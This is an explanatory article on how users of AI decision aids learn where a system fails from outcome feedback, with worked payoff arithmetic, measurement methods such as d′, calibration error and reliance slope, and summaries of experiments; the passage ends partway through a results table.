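# How users learn where an AI system fails by seeing whether its recommendations were right

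## What a user has to learn about an AI's errors

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend decisions, which a person then accepts or overrides. Hospitals use such systems to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, courts to predict reoffending, and lenders to predict default. The systems often make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others. A person who uses the same system many times and finds out which of its recommendations were right can learn which kinds of case it gets wrong more often. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and machine learning study this knowledge because it lets people judge when to follow a system's recommendations.

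### The decision cycle

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe AI-assisted decision-making as a cycle that repeats with every case. The AI recommends an action, which may be wrong, and the person decides what to do. The environment then returns a reward whose size depends on what the person did, what the best action would have been, and the resources used, such as time. In their model, the person can either act on the recommendation (*reliance*) or set it aside (*overriding*). *Outcome feedback* is information the person receives after the decision about whether the AI's recommendation was right.

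To study how users learn where an AI fails, researchers built an online game in which workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The game assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defects. A worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right one. Workers could improve only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, and with practice they did. Real work is rarely this simple, since a doctor who uses a diagnostic system learns about the disease as well as the system, and has no button that is always right.

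The same cycle also applies to tasks where the AI's output isn't simply right or wrong. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave people French audio with a machine translation into English. For each sentence, the user either kept the machine translation or spent points on a professional one. A question-answering program then used the finished passage to answer a question, and the user's reward depended on whether the answer was correct. A clumsy translation can still be good enough to answer the question, so users had to predict which flaws would lead to a wrong answer. This is harder than predicting whether a label is right.

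### Failure regions and mental models

A *failure region* is a describable set of cases in which the AI is wrong much more often than elsewhere, such as handwritten forms or patients under thirty with low blood pressure. Research papers call the edge of this region the "error boundary", but their usage varies slightly. Bansal and colleagues formally define the error boundary as a function that marks every case as one the AI gets right or one it gets wrong, while *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) uses the term for the regions of error themselves. Both senses are unrelated to a classifier's decision boundary, which separates the cases it gives one label from those it gives another.

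A description of where an AI fails has to use features that the person can see. An AI may use laboratory results that a doctor has not read, and the doctor may know something that is not in the record, such as that a patient skips medication. Cases that differ for the AI can then look identical to the person, and the errors among them look partly random. Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary *stochastic* when no description the person could use separates the errors cleanly from the successes. In practice, most of the difficulty comes from such regions, where the AI is often but not always wrong.

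A user's *mental model* is their belief about which cases the AI gets right and which it gets wrong. In its simplest form, it is a list of the kinds of case on which the user trusts the AI. A richer version, used in the arithmetic below, attaches a probability to each kind. A mental model can be too broad or too narrow. For example, a clerk who has seen the AI fail on handwritten forms might stop trusting it on every scanned form, which is too broad, or only on forms handwritten in blue ink, which is too narrow.

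Other authors use "mental model" more broadly, to include ideas about how a system works inside. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites earlier research on a collaborative game in which users' mental models of an AI had three components: its overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics, and its behaviour on a single output. Knowing where the system fails is closest to the component about topics. Users can know this without understanding how the system works inside, and a roughly correct idea of how it works may not tell them which cases to double-check.

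### Break-even accuracy

How often the AI must be right before its advice is worth taking depends on the stakes. In the assembly-line game, Bansal and colleagues imitated high-stakes work by making the penalty for accepting a wrong answer four times the reward for accepting a right one.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Override | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right on the case at hand. Accepting pays, on average,

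4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

and overriding pays nothing. The two are equal when *p* = 0.80. This is the *break-even accuracy*: above 80% a person does better by accepting, and below 80% by overriding. Marvin's own accuracy in one version of the game was exactly 80%. As Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out, a worker who always accepted could therefore expect to earn nothing, and so could a worker who always pressed "compute". Only a worker who knew when to accept could expect a profit.

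The threshold moves with the circumstances. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a general form. Count the reward for a correct decision as one unit, and let β be the penalty for a wrong decision, λ the cost of solving the case oneself, and *a* the person's own accuracy. The person should accept when the AI's chance of being right is at least

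*a* − λ / (1 + β).

With 4 cents as the unit, the assembly-line game has β = 4, λ = 1 and *a* = 1, so the threshold is again 0.80. If the person is right only 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.70, because the person is now a worse alternative to the AI. If checking costs half as much and the person is still always right, the threshold rises to 0.90. The derivation assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case, which can easily be false, because a clerk may also misread the handwriting that a machine misreads.

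The translation study had different rules but a similar threshold. A correct answer earned 12 points if the user had kept every machine translation, or 9 if the user had replaced one sentence out of four. A wrong answer caused by a bad translation lost 6 points. If a user doubts one of the four sentences and is sure of the rest, keeping the doubtful translation earns 12*p* − 6(1 − *p*) points on average, and replacing it earns 9. The user should therefore keep it only if *p*, the probability that it is good enough, is above five in six, or about 83%.

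### Why overall accuracy is not enough

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI to check claims. A claims handler sees each recommendation and accepts or overrides it, with the payoffs in the table above. Five percent of claims are handwritten and the rest are printed. The AI is right on 60% of the handwritten claims and 98% of the printed ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 96.1%.

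| Claims | Share of all claims | AI right | Average result of accepting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 95% | 98% | +3.6 cents |
| Handwritten | 5% | 60% | −4.0 cents |
| All | 100% | 96.1% | +3.2 cents |

A handler who knows only the AI's average accuracy will accept everything, since 96.1% is far above the break-even accuracy of 80%. But handwritten claims, which are one in twenty, contain slightly more than half of the errors, and accepting one loses 4 cents on average. Over 1,000 claims, a handler who accepts everything earns 3,220 cents and lets 39 errors through, while one who overrides the AI on the 50 handwritten claims earns 3,420 cents and lets 19 through.

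A handler who could tell whether the AI was right on every claim would earn 3,844 cents. The handwriting rule closes about a third of the gap between that amount and what a handler who always accepts would earn. A handler who follows the rule still accepts the AI's 19 errors on printed claims and checks 30 handwritten claims that the AI had right. No better rule exists for someone who can see only whether a claim is printed or handwritten.

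Not every failure region calls for a change of behaviour. If a wrongly accepted claim cost 4 cents instead of 16, the break-even accuracy would be 50%, and the handler should accept the handwritten claims too, even though the AI's accuracy on them would be the same. The location of the errors affects the decision when the break-even accuracy lies between the AI's accuracy inside the region and its accuracy outside.

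The distinction between a system's average accuracy and its accuracy in a particular region predates current AI. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, process controllers and other machinery, and distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See called trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. They said trust has high *functional specificity* when it follows the abilities of particular functions or modes, and low specificity when it follows only those of the system as a whole. The handler who accepts everything because the AI is right 96% of the time has well-calibrated trust of low specificity.

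People can learn how reliable a machine is overall by using it. In the experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants who used more reliable automation trusted it more after 40 trials, although their trust also depended on how trusting they were at the start. Learning which kinds of errors a system makes seems harder. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes users of an AI assistant that judged whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels. After working with it, 72% said they didn't know or weren't sure what types of error it made. When asked directly, 62% thought it erred equally often on both kinds of vessel, and this was the most common answer whether the designers had balanced the assistant's errors or made one kind more frequent. These are questionnaire answers, and some users may have acted on knowledge they couldn't put into words.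 Still, the results suggest that experience with a system shouldn't be taken as proof that a user knows where it fails.

### What one outcome should teach

Suppose the handler accepts a handwritten claim and learns that the AI was wrong. How far should that lower the handler's belief about handwritten claims in general? Statisticians have a standard answer, *Beta–Bernoulli updating*. "Bernoulli" refers to an outcome with only two values, here right and wrong, and "Beta" to a family of probability distributions over numbers between 0 and 1, which here represent the AI's possible accuracies. The rule for the average belief needs only counting:

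new belief = (S × prior + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

The *prior* is the accuracy the user expected before seeing any outcomes. The *prior strength*, S, is the number of imagined past cases that this expectation counts as. A handler with a prior of 0.70 and S = 10 starts as if they had already seen seven successes and three failures. If they then see three real successes and two real failures, their new belief is (7 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.67. This is closer to the prior than to the observed success rate of 0.60 because the ten imagined cases outweigh the five real ones. With S = 2, the same outcomes would give 0.63, and with S = 100 the belief would hardly move.

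Under the rule, the order of the outcomes makes no difference, so a user whose belief depends on whether the failures came first or last is departing from it. A failure should also often move the belief further than a success does. From 0.70 with S = 10, one success raises the belief to 0.73, while one failure lowers it to 0.64. The size of the drop divided by the size of the rise equals the current belief divided by one minus that belief. For a user who thinks the AI is right 96% of the time, a single error should therefore count 24 times as much as a single success, so a sharp drop in trust after a mistake is not in itself a bias.

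If a user gives failures more weight than the rule allows, their estimate of the AI's accuracy stays too low. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a version of the rule with separate weights for successes and failures to the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated surveillance drones. For most participants, the weight on failures was larger. If a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, belief in an AI that is right 90% of the time settles near 78%, however long the person watches. That is below the 80% break-even accuracy in the claims example, so this user would end up overriding an AI whose recommendations they should accept. Guo and Yang modelled reported trust, which may differ from a person's estimate of accuracy. Participants gave a new rating after every trial, but each rating covered the drones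 as a whole.

To locate failures, the user has to apply the rule separately to each kind of case. Suppose the handler starts with a prior of 0.90 and S = 10, then sees 186 successes on 190 printed claims and 6 on 10 handwritten ones. A handler who keeps one tally gets 201/210, or 0.96, and accepts every recommendation. A handler who keeps two tallies, each starting from the same prior, gets 0.975 for printed claims and 15/20, or 0.75, for handwritten ones, and starts to override the AI on the handwritten claims. With more outcomes, the single tally would settle at 96.1%, and the handler who relies on it would still accept every recommendation.

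Before splitting the tally by handwriting, the user has to notice that handwriting matters, among all the other ways in which claims differ. The formula doesn't help with finding the right feature, which is a large part of what people find hard. It also assumes that the AI's accuracy on each kind of case is constant, which fails when the developer replaces the model.

### Which outcomes a user sees

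A user can add to a tally only after finding out whether the AI was right, and the user's own decision may affect whether they find out. In the payoff table, a user who accepts the recommendation always finds out, because they gain 4 cents if the AI was right and lose 16 if it was wrong. A user who overrides it gets 0 in both cases, so the payoff doesn't show whether the AI was right. They can still find out if the screen shows the correct answer, or if they work out the answer themselves and compare it with the recommendation.

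At the insurer, the opposite could well be true. A handler who overrides the AI and reads a claim with care will usually see whether the recommendation was sound, but a wrong decision made by accepting the recommendation may come to light only if the customer complains. When outcomes become visible only for some decisions, this is called *selective feedback*. In principle, a user may see outcomes after accepting, after overriding, after both, or after neither. If the user sees no outcomes in either case, the tallies stay at the prior.

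Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that people learn from performance feedback where their own abilities and the AI's complement each other. Their framework is conceptual, and they offer this link as a proposition for experiments to test. Users can also learn about an AI's errors without seeing outcomes, if developers who already know how the system performs on particular groups of cases tell them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls this information behaviour descriptions. Where developers have not found the failure region, the outcomes users see may be the only evidence of it, and a handler who sees outcomes only after accepting a recommendation stops getting that evidence once they start to override. Their tally for handwritten claims then stays at 0.75, even if the AI later gets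 better at reading them.

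## How to measure what users know about where the AI fails

The claims handler keeps the tallies mentally, so an insurer has to infer from what its handlers say or do whether they have found the failure region. The most direct method is to show a handler new claims and ask whether the AI is right about each one. The insurer could also ask how accurate the AI is on each kind of claim, watch which recommendations the handler accepts, or calculate how much the handler's decisions cost. The last two take none of the handler's time because the system already logs decisions, but they also depend on things other than the handler's knowledge of the AI's errors.

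### Predicting whether the AI is right

In a prediction test, the user sees a case and the AI's recommendation, but not the outcome, and says whether the recommendation is right. The cases have to be new, because a user may remember the outcomes of old ones. Two rates describe the answers:

hit rate = right AI answers that the user judges right / all right AI answers

false alarm rate = wrong AI answers that the user judges right / all wrong AI answers

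Take a user who says "right" for 45 of 50 right answers and for 20 of 50 wrong ones. The hit rate is 0.90 and the false alarm rate is 0.40. Neither means much alone, since a user who says "right" every time has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise, combines the two into a measure of *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

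d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion *p* of the area below it. For this user, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so d′ is about 1.53. A d′ of zero means the user says "right" equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The formula assumes that the user's impression of how good an answer looks varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. It also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

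The share of correct judgements is a simpler score, but it depends heavily on how often the AI is right. This user judged 75 of the 100 test answers correctly. On the insurer's ordinary claims, where the AI is right 96.1% of the time, the same two rates would give about 89% correct judgements, while someone who said "right" to everything would score 96%. Saying "right" to everything doesn't produce a high d′, because d′ uses the two rates separately. However, a precise estimate of d′ requires a fair number of wrong AI answers. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a 95% confidence interval around 1.53 runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. With ten of each, it would run from about 0.2 to 2.9.

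Even a user who knows the failure region perfectly will not get a very high d′ if the region is stochastic. A handler who judges the AI right on every printed claim and wrong on every handwritten one has a hit rate of 0.97, but also a false alarm rate of 0.49, because nearly half of the AI's errors are on printed claims. That gives a d′ of about 1.9, so a score of 1.53 is not far below the best possible with the handwriting rule.

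The wording of the question also matters. If handlers are asked whether the AI will be right or wrong, those who want to give as many correct answers as possible should say "right" even for handwritten claims, because the AI is right on 60% of them. They will then say "right" for every claim and appear to know nothing about where the AI fails. It is safer to ask for the chance that the AI is right, from 0 to 100, and to count an answer as "right" only if it is above the break-even accuracy, which is 80% in the claims example.

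A high d′ can also come from the user's own skill. Someone who can solve the case will notice a wrong recommendation without knowing where the AI usually fails. Bansal and colleagues kept skill from helping in the assembly-line game by assigning labels at random, which isn't possible with real claims. Researchers can instead hide the recommendation and ask the user whether the AI will get the claim right. The user then has no recommendation to check and has to predict from the features of the claim.

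### Asking how accurate the AI is on each kind of case

A quicker method is to ask the handler how often the AI is right on handwritten claims and on printed ones, then compare the answers with the records. This takes a minute, but the questions have to name the kinds of case, which suggests to the handler that handwriting might matter. A handler who had never thought about it may then guess correctly that machines read handwriting less accurately. The questions may also miss patterns that users have noticed.

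If users have given a chance for each of many cases, *expected calibration error* summarises how far those chances are from the truth. To calculate it, sort the cases into groups with similar stated chances and compare each group's average stated chance with the share of cases in which the AI was right:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |share right − average stated chance|

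Suppose a user gives the AI a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 claims and a 70% chance on each of another 40. If the AI gets 54 of the first group and 20 of the second right, the user's error is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.70| = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't show that the user knows where the AI fails. A handler who estimates the AI's accuracy at 96.1% for every claim has an error of zero, and so does one who estimates 98% for printed claims and 60% for handwritten ones. The insurer can tell them apart only by calculating the gap between estimated and actual accuracy separately for each kind of claim. The first handler is 2 points too low on printed claims and 36 points too high on handwritten ones. Averaging these two gaps, weighted by the number of claims, would give only 3.6 points, so it is better to report them separately.

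*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes a similar-sounding measure called the calibration gap. It is the average absolute difference between the user's confidence in each case and the outcome, which is scored 1 if the user's final decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The measure concerns the user's decisions rather than the AI's recommendations, and overconfident people can get better (lower) scores on it. A person who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a gap of 0.32, while an equally accurate person who always reports 100% has a gap of 0.20. Expected calibration error would be zero for the first person and 0.20 for the second.

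### Why a trust rating cannot locate errors

Many studies use general trust questionnaires, in which people rate statements such as "I trust the system" from 1 to 5. This produces one number for the whole system, and people with different beliefs about where the errors are can give the same number. Even an exact estimate of overall accuracy has this problem. A claims handler who expects 96.1% accuracy overall might believe that the AI is right on 98% of printed claims and 60% of handwritten ones, or that it is right on 95.9% of printed claims and all handwritten ones. A handler with the first belief should check the handwritten claims, while a handler with the second should accept them all.

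Asking users to rate their trust again after each outcome, as Guo and Yang did, doesn't show whether they have learned where the AI fails. For example, after the AI makes an error on a handwritten claim, the claims handler's rating falls whether the handler has become wary of the AI's work on handwritten claims or of the whole system.

Trust ratings also predict behaviour poorly. Lee notes that people under time pressure may follow advice they say they distrust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They argue that trust ratings don't measure this, because it has to be judged case by case. Twenty of the experiments also collected subjective ratings, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the ratings as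 evidence that users know where the errors are.

### Watching what users accept and override

Lee's proposal is a set of metrics for judging whether users are ready to work with an AI system. The metrics cover the outcomes of decisions, the way people use the AI's advice, the harm that results, and changes over time, and an organisation can calculate most of them from its logs. The paper reports no experiment, and Lee describes the set as a starting point for discussion. The measures of reliance resemble the hit rate and false alarm rate, but they use decisions in place of judgements:

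accept-on-correct = share of right recommendations that match the user's final decision

accept-on-wrong = share of wrong recommendations that match the user's final decision

reliance slope = accept-on-correct − accept-on-wrong

A user who accepts everything has a slope of 0, and one who accepts only right recommendations has a slope of 1. The handler who overrides the AI on all handwritten claims has a slope of 0.97 − 0.49 = 0.48.

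The stakes affect these figures. With a penalty of only 4 cents for a wrongly accepted claim, the same handler would rightly accept everything, and the slope would drop to 0 although the handler knew just as much about the AI's errors. Skill can raise the slope even when a handler knows nothing about those errors. Suppose a second handler decides every claim without looking at the recommendation and is right 95% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. If the only possible decisions are to pay or refuse, this handler agrees with 95% of the AI's right recommendations and 5% of its wrong ones. The slope is 0.90, nearly twice that of the handler who knows where the AI fails.

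Recording the user's own answer before showing the recommendation helps researchers see whether the recommendation changed it. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure with more than one step. Researchers learn little about the user's view of the AI when the user's first answer already matches the recommendation, so the informative cases are those in which the two differ. Lee's metrics also include the number of decisions that people change from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, after seeing the advice. A claims handler who switches to the AI's answer on printed claims but keeps their own on handwritten ones probably knows something about where the AI fails, although a handler who was simply more confident at reading handwriting would show the same pattern.

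### Regret

*Regret* is the difference between what the user earned and what a better-informed user would have earned on the same cases. In the assembly-line game, a worker's regret is 16 cents for accepting a wrong answer and 4 cents for overriding a right one. Unlike the reliance slope, regret weights mistakes by how much money they cost.

The result depends on which better-informed user is the standard. Bansal and colleagues compared workers with an *oracle*, an imaginary player who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong. That standard is fair when the AI always fails inside the region and never outside it, but too high when the region is stochastic. Against the oracle, a handler who follows the handwriting rule has a regret of 424 cents on 1,000 claims, even though that rule is the best one available. It is fairer to compare handlers with a user who knows only the failure region. Against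 that user, the rule-following handler has no regret, and a handler who accepts everything has a regret of 200 cents, all from the 50 handwritten claims.

Lee uses a different oracle, which picks the right answer whenever the user's first answer or the AI's recommendation was right. Regret is then the share of cases in which the final decision was wrong even though one of the two was right. This measures how many errors good teamwork could have avoided, but it counts every avoidable error equally, and to avoid them all a user would need to know which of the two was right in each case.

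Regret doesn't show why a worker lost money. They may not have known the region, may have known it but not been paying attention, or may have tried something out to see what would happen. The choice of participants also affects the results. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and removed the bottom quarter by performance, to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried but never found the region, in which case the averages make learning look easier than it was.

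### An experiment that asked after every outcome

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked people's estimates of an AI's accuracy from one outcome to the next. In their study, 240 adults in the United States worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials.

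On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. The AI's errors were random within each task, so the experiment can show whether people learned that the AI was worse at grammar than at pictures, but not whether they could learn which sentences it got wrong.

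Before each task, the researchers also asked for a first estimate and for two hypothetical ones: what participants would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The gap between the two hypothetical answers reveals the prior strength, S. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, the two answers differ by 1 / (S + 1), so

S = 1 / (gap between the two answers) − 1.

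If a user would raise their estimate to 73% after a right answer and lower it to 64% after a wrong one, the gap is 0.09, which implies a prior strength of about 10.

Participants' estimates of how often the AI was right partly carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 percentage points higher a participant's final estimate was in one task, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. In a simpler analysis that did not adjust for some people giving higher estimates throughout, the carry-over was about 4 points for every 10. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the participant's final estimate.

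Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. But the participants did not know that, and it is reasonable to treat a system's performance on one task as some evidence about the next. So a user's first estimate for handwritten claims will partly reflect the kind of claim they have just worked on. Varying the order of claims between users keeps this from favouring one kind.

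The experiment also confirms that acceptance partly reflects users' confidence in their own ability, so it isn't a pure measure of what they believe about the AI. In a model that included both factors, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy went with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, and 10 points more confidence in one's own ability went with about 14% lower odds.

Within each task, participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but by less than the Beta–Bernoulli rule prescribed given their prior strength. Prior strength was calculated from participants' answers about how far a hypothetical outcome would move their estimates. The slope of actual changes against prescribed changes would be 1 if people followed the rule exactly. It was 0.52 among participants whose hypothetical answers were consistent enough to use, and 0.47 to 0.49 with other ways of handling inconsistent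 answers. These slopes depend on how well people predict their own reactions. If people exaggerate how far one outcome would move them, the calculated prior strength is too low and the prescribed changes are too large, so people appear to update less adequately than they do.

### What a still slider means

In *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), the same researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, reanalysed all 7,200 trials and showed that the average combined two very different kinds of response. After feedback, 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change at all, and 76.4% changed by less than 5 points. The researchers then recalculated the slope, leaving out more and more of the unchanged reports.

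| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports with a usable benchmark | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without the series that a "no change" model fitted best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only series with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

The last row includes only reports that changed, so it doesn't show that people learn at almost the ideal rate once they pay attention. A learning rate also has to count the occasions when an outcome had no visible effect. The reports that changed aren't a random sample either, because a report was more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the participant expected. Biswas and colleagues describe 0.949 as a way of breaking down the average, and warn against reading it as a sign of near-ideal learning.

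Rounding alone can produce a misleading figure of this kind. Suppose a user starts at 80 and sees five failures. Under the rule, the user's belief should drop by 4 points each time, or 20 in total, but it drops by only 2 each time, or 10 in total, to 78, 76, 74, 72 and finally 70. If the user rounds to the nearest 5, the slider reads 80, 75, 75, 70 and 70. It moves only twice, by 5 points each time, so a measure based on those two movements would wrongly show the user overreacting, since 5 is more than the prescribed 4.

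In the same example, the slider stays at 80 after the first failure, although the user has learned something from that failure. When the slider doesn't move, the user's belief may not have changed, it may have changed too little to be worth reporting, or the user may have been tired of answering. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

Unchanged slider reports are still a problem. Participants who never moved the slider in any of the 30 trials began with estimates about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, much like everyone else. They ended about 30 points away, while the others had come within 21, even though the outcomes both groups saw contradicted their estimates by just as much. Some of those who never moved the slider probably did fail to learn, but it would be unwise to identify them from their slider reports. When the researchers simulated series of ten reports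 from a model in which beliefs never change, their method correctly identified that model only 60% of the time.

A user who doesn't move the slider may still know where the AI fails. One way to check is to show the user two new cases, one from each side of the suspected boundary, and ask which one the AI is more likely to get wrong. A user who keeps choosing correctly has learned where the errors are.

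### A short test procedure

An organisation can combine these measures in a test that users take before, during and after their use of the AI. In the claims example, the test would work as follows.

1. Describe the suspected failure region in terms that users can see, such as "handwritten claims", and use past cases with known outcomes to work out the AI's accuracy inside and outside it.
2. For each test, draw 50 new cases at random from inside the region and 50 from outside, and shuffle them. Don't select equal numbers of right and wrong answers within each group. If the AI were wrong on half of the handwritten cases and half of the printed ones, knowing about handwriting would be no help in the test.
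3. Show each case without the outcome and ask for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI gets it right. If users could solve the cases themselves, hide the recommendation as well. Give no feedback, or the test will become a lesson.
4. Compare the average answer inside the region with the average outside, and both with the AI's actual accuracy. Then count answers above the break-even accuracy as "right" and calculate the hit rate, false alarm rate and d′.
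5. Compare the results with the log of what users accepted and overrode. If they know the region but accept everything inside it, look at the stakes, their workload and their confidence in their own judgement before giving them more training.

The first test is necessary because some users will suspect from the start that the AI has trouble with handwriting, and the organisation should not attribute that knowledge to experience with the AI. A later test, some weeks after regular use has ended, shows whether the knowledge lasts. Lee measures retention as the absolute difference between a user's scores in two sessions, with a smaller difference meaning better retention. A handler who accepts everything in both sessions has perfect retention by that measure, so the scores themselves have to be reported as well. If possible, a second group should take the same tests without using the AI in between,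 since people may improve simply by answering the questions repeatedly.

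## How that knowledge grows when every outcome is shown

An organisation can repeat any of these measures while a user works with the AI and plot the results against the number of trials to produce a *learning curve*. Learning should be easiest when users find out straight after every decision whether the AI was right, and most experiments give them this feedback. In one experiment, workers had to discover which objects an AI misjudged. In another, participants had to learn how much to trust an AI's confidence scores. Most people improved within a few dozen trials when the pattern was simple, but individuals learned more unevenly than the average curves suggest.

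### The assembly-line game

The objects in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game differed in a few features, such as size, shape and colour. In the basic version, Marvin was wrong about every object in one group, such as red squares, and right about all the others. Some features are easier to notice than others, so the researchers gave different workers different but equivalent groups, such as red squares or blue circles. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and earned about $20 an hour on average. After the researchers excluded the bottom quarter of workers, each condition had about 19.

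Regret, measured against the oracle, fell as the rounds went on. In the version where Marvin is right 80% of the time, workers who always accept, always press "compute", or randomly mix the two earn nothing on average, so their regret is 3.2 cents a round. Average regret can stay below that only if the worker has some idea of which objects Marvin gets wrong. Regret was higher early in the game and in rounds where Marvin was wrong, because workers who hadn't found the region where it fails accepted those answers and lost 16 cents each time.

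### One worker's path

Bansal and colleagues also traced one worker's decisions. The objects she saw had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. Early on, she accepted Marvin's answer for a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She then began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers for small blue ones, and lost money on several before she eventually overrode those too. Then she accepted an answer for a small red circle, a case she had seemed to understand, and lost money again. After that, she overrode Marvin on all small circles and accepted its other answers. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

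Her first rule, "small red circles", was too narrow, which Bansal and colleagues call over-fitted. "Small objects" would have been too broad, or over-generalised. A rule can also have both faults, as "small red objects" does by leaving out small blue circles and including small red squares.

These faults aren't equally harmful. Suppose size, shape and colour have two values each, and all eight combinations are equally common. Marvin is wrong about small circles, and a worker plays 80 rounds without changing their mind.

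| Where the worker thinks Marvin fails | Earnings over 80 rounds |
|---|---|
| Small circles (correct) | 240 cents |
| All small objects (too broad) | 160 cents |
| Small red circles (too narrow) | 80 cents |
| Small red objects (both faults) | 40 cents |
| Nowhere | −80 cents |

The worker whose rule is too broad earns twice as much as the one whose rule is too narrow, because a needless override costs only 4 cents. If accepting a wrong answer also cost 4 cents, the worker with the narrow rule would earn more, 200 cents compared with 160. A narrow rule is also easier to correct, because the worker loses 16 cents each time Marvin fails on an object the rule leaves out. A worker who overrides Marvin on all small objects earns 0 each time, and has to compare Marvin's answers with the computed ones to discover that Marvin was right about the small squares.

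The researchers inferred the traced worker's rules from her decisions and suggest that she finally combined the lessons of her earlier mistakes. But she may have known the full rule before the last mistake and stopped paying attention for a moment, or she may have ended with two memorised rules, one for red and one for blue. Testing her on a small circle in a new colour would have helped to show whether her rule was general.

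One worker's knowledge grew in jumps, although average regret across workers fell gradually. If workers find the failure region at different times, their average regret declines smoothly even when each worker's drops abruptly. An insurer whose handlers' average regret falls by half can't tell from that average whether every handler has learned half of the failure region or half the handlers have learned all of it. It has to plot each handler's curve separately, because handlers who have learned none of the region need help, while those who have learned half may only need more time.

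### Complicated and random failure regions

The complexity of the failure region affected how much workers learned. They earned more when one combination of two features described the region, such as red squares, than when it took two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible regions to consider. Randomness in Marvin's errors also made learning harder. When Marvin was never wrong outside the region, workers still made better decisions over time, even if it was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects inside. When it was wrong about 85% of objects inside the region and 15% outside, the share of workers making the right choice stayed close to half throughout.

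Some of this flatness may come from the payoffs. Outside the region, where Marvin was right 85% of the time, accepting an answer earned 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was never wrong there. Workers who gave up and pressed "compute" every time lost little. But they could still have found the region, since a worker who followed it would have made the right choice in 85% of rounds. The result suggests that people have trouble finding a region when they also see errors outside it, at least when finding it earns them so little. Most real systems make some errors everywhere, so this condition is closer to the insurer's situation than the basic game is.

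### Learning what a confidence score is worth

Many AI systems show a confidence score with each recommendation, and users can treat the score as another feature of the case. If an AI is usually wrong when it shows 60% confidence, those cases form a failure region. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can find such a region when the scores are misleading.

The 200 participants each did 50 trials online. On each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could not check the AI's answer by looking. The researchers made the AI right on half the trials, so always saying "right" or always saying "wrong" would score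 about 50%. Each correct judgement earned one cent.

Li and Steyvers assigned participants at random to one of four relations between confidence and accuracy. The confidence figures in the table are medians.

| Relation | Confidence when AI right | Confidence when AI wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
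| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

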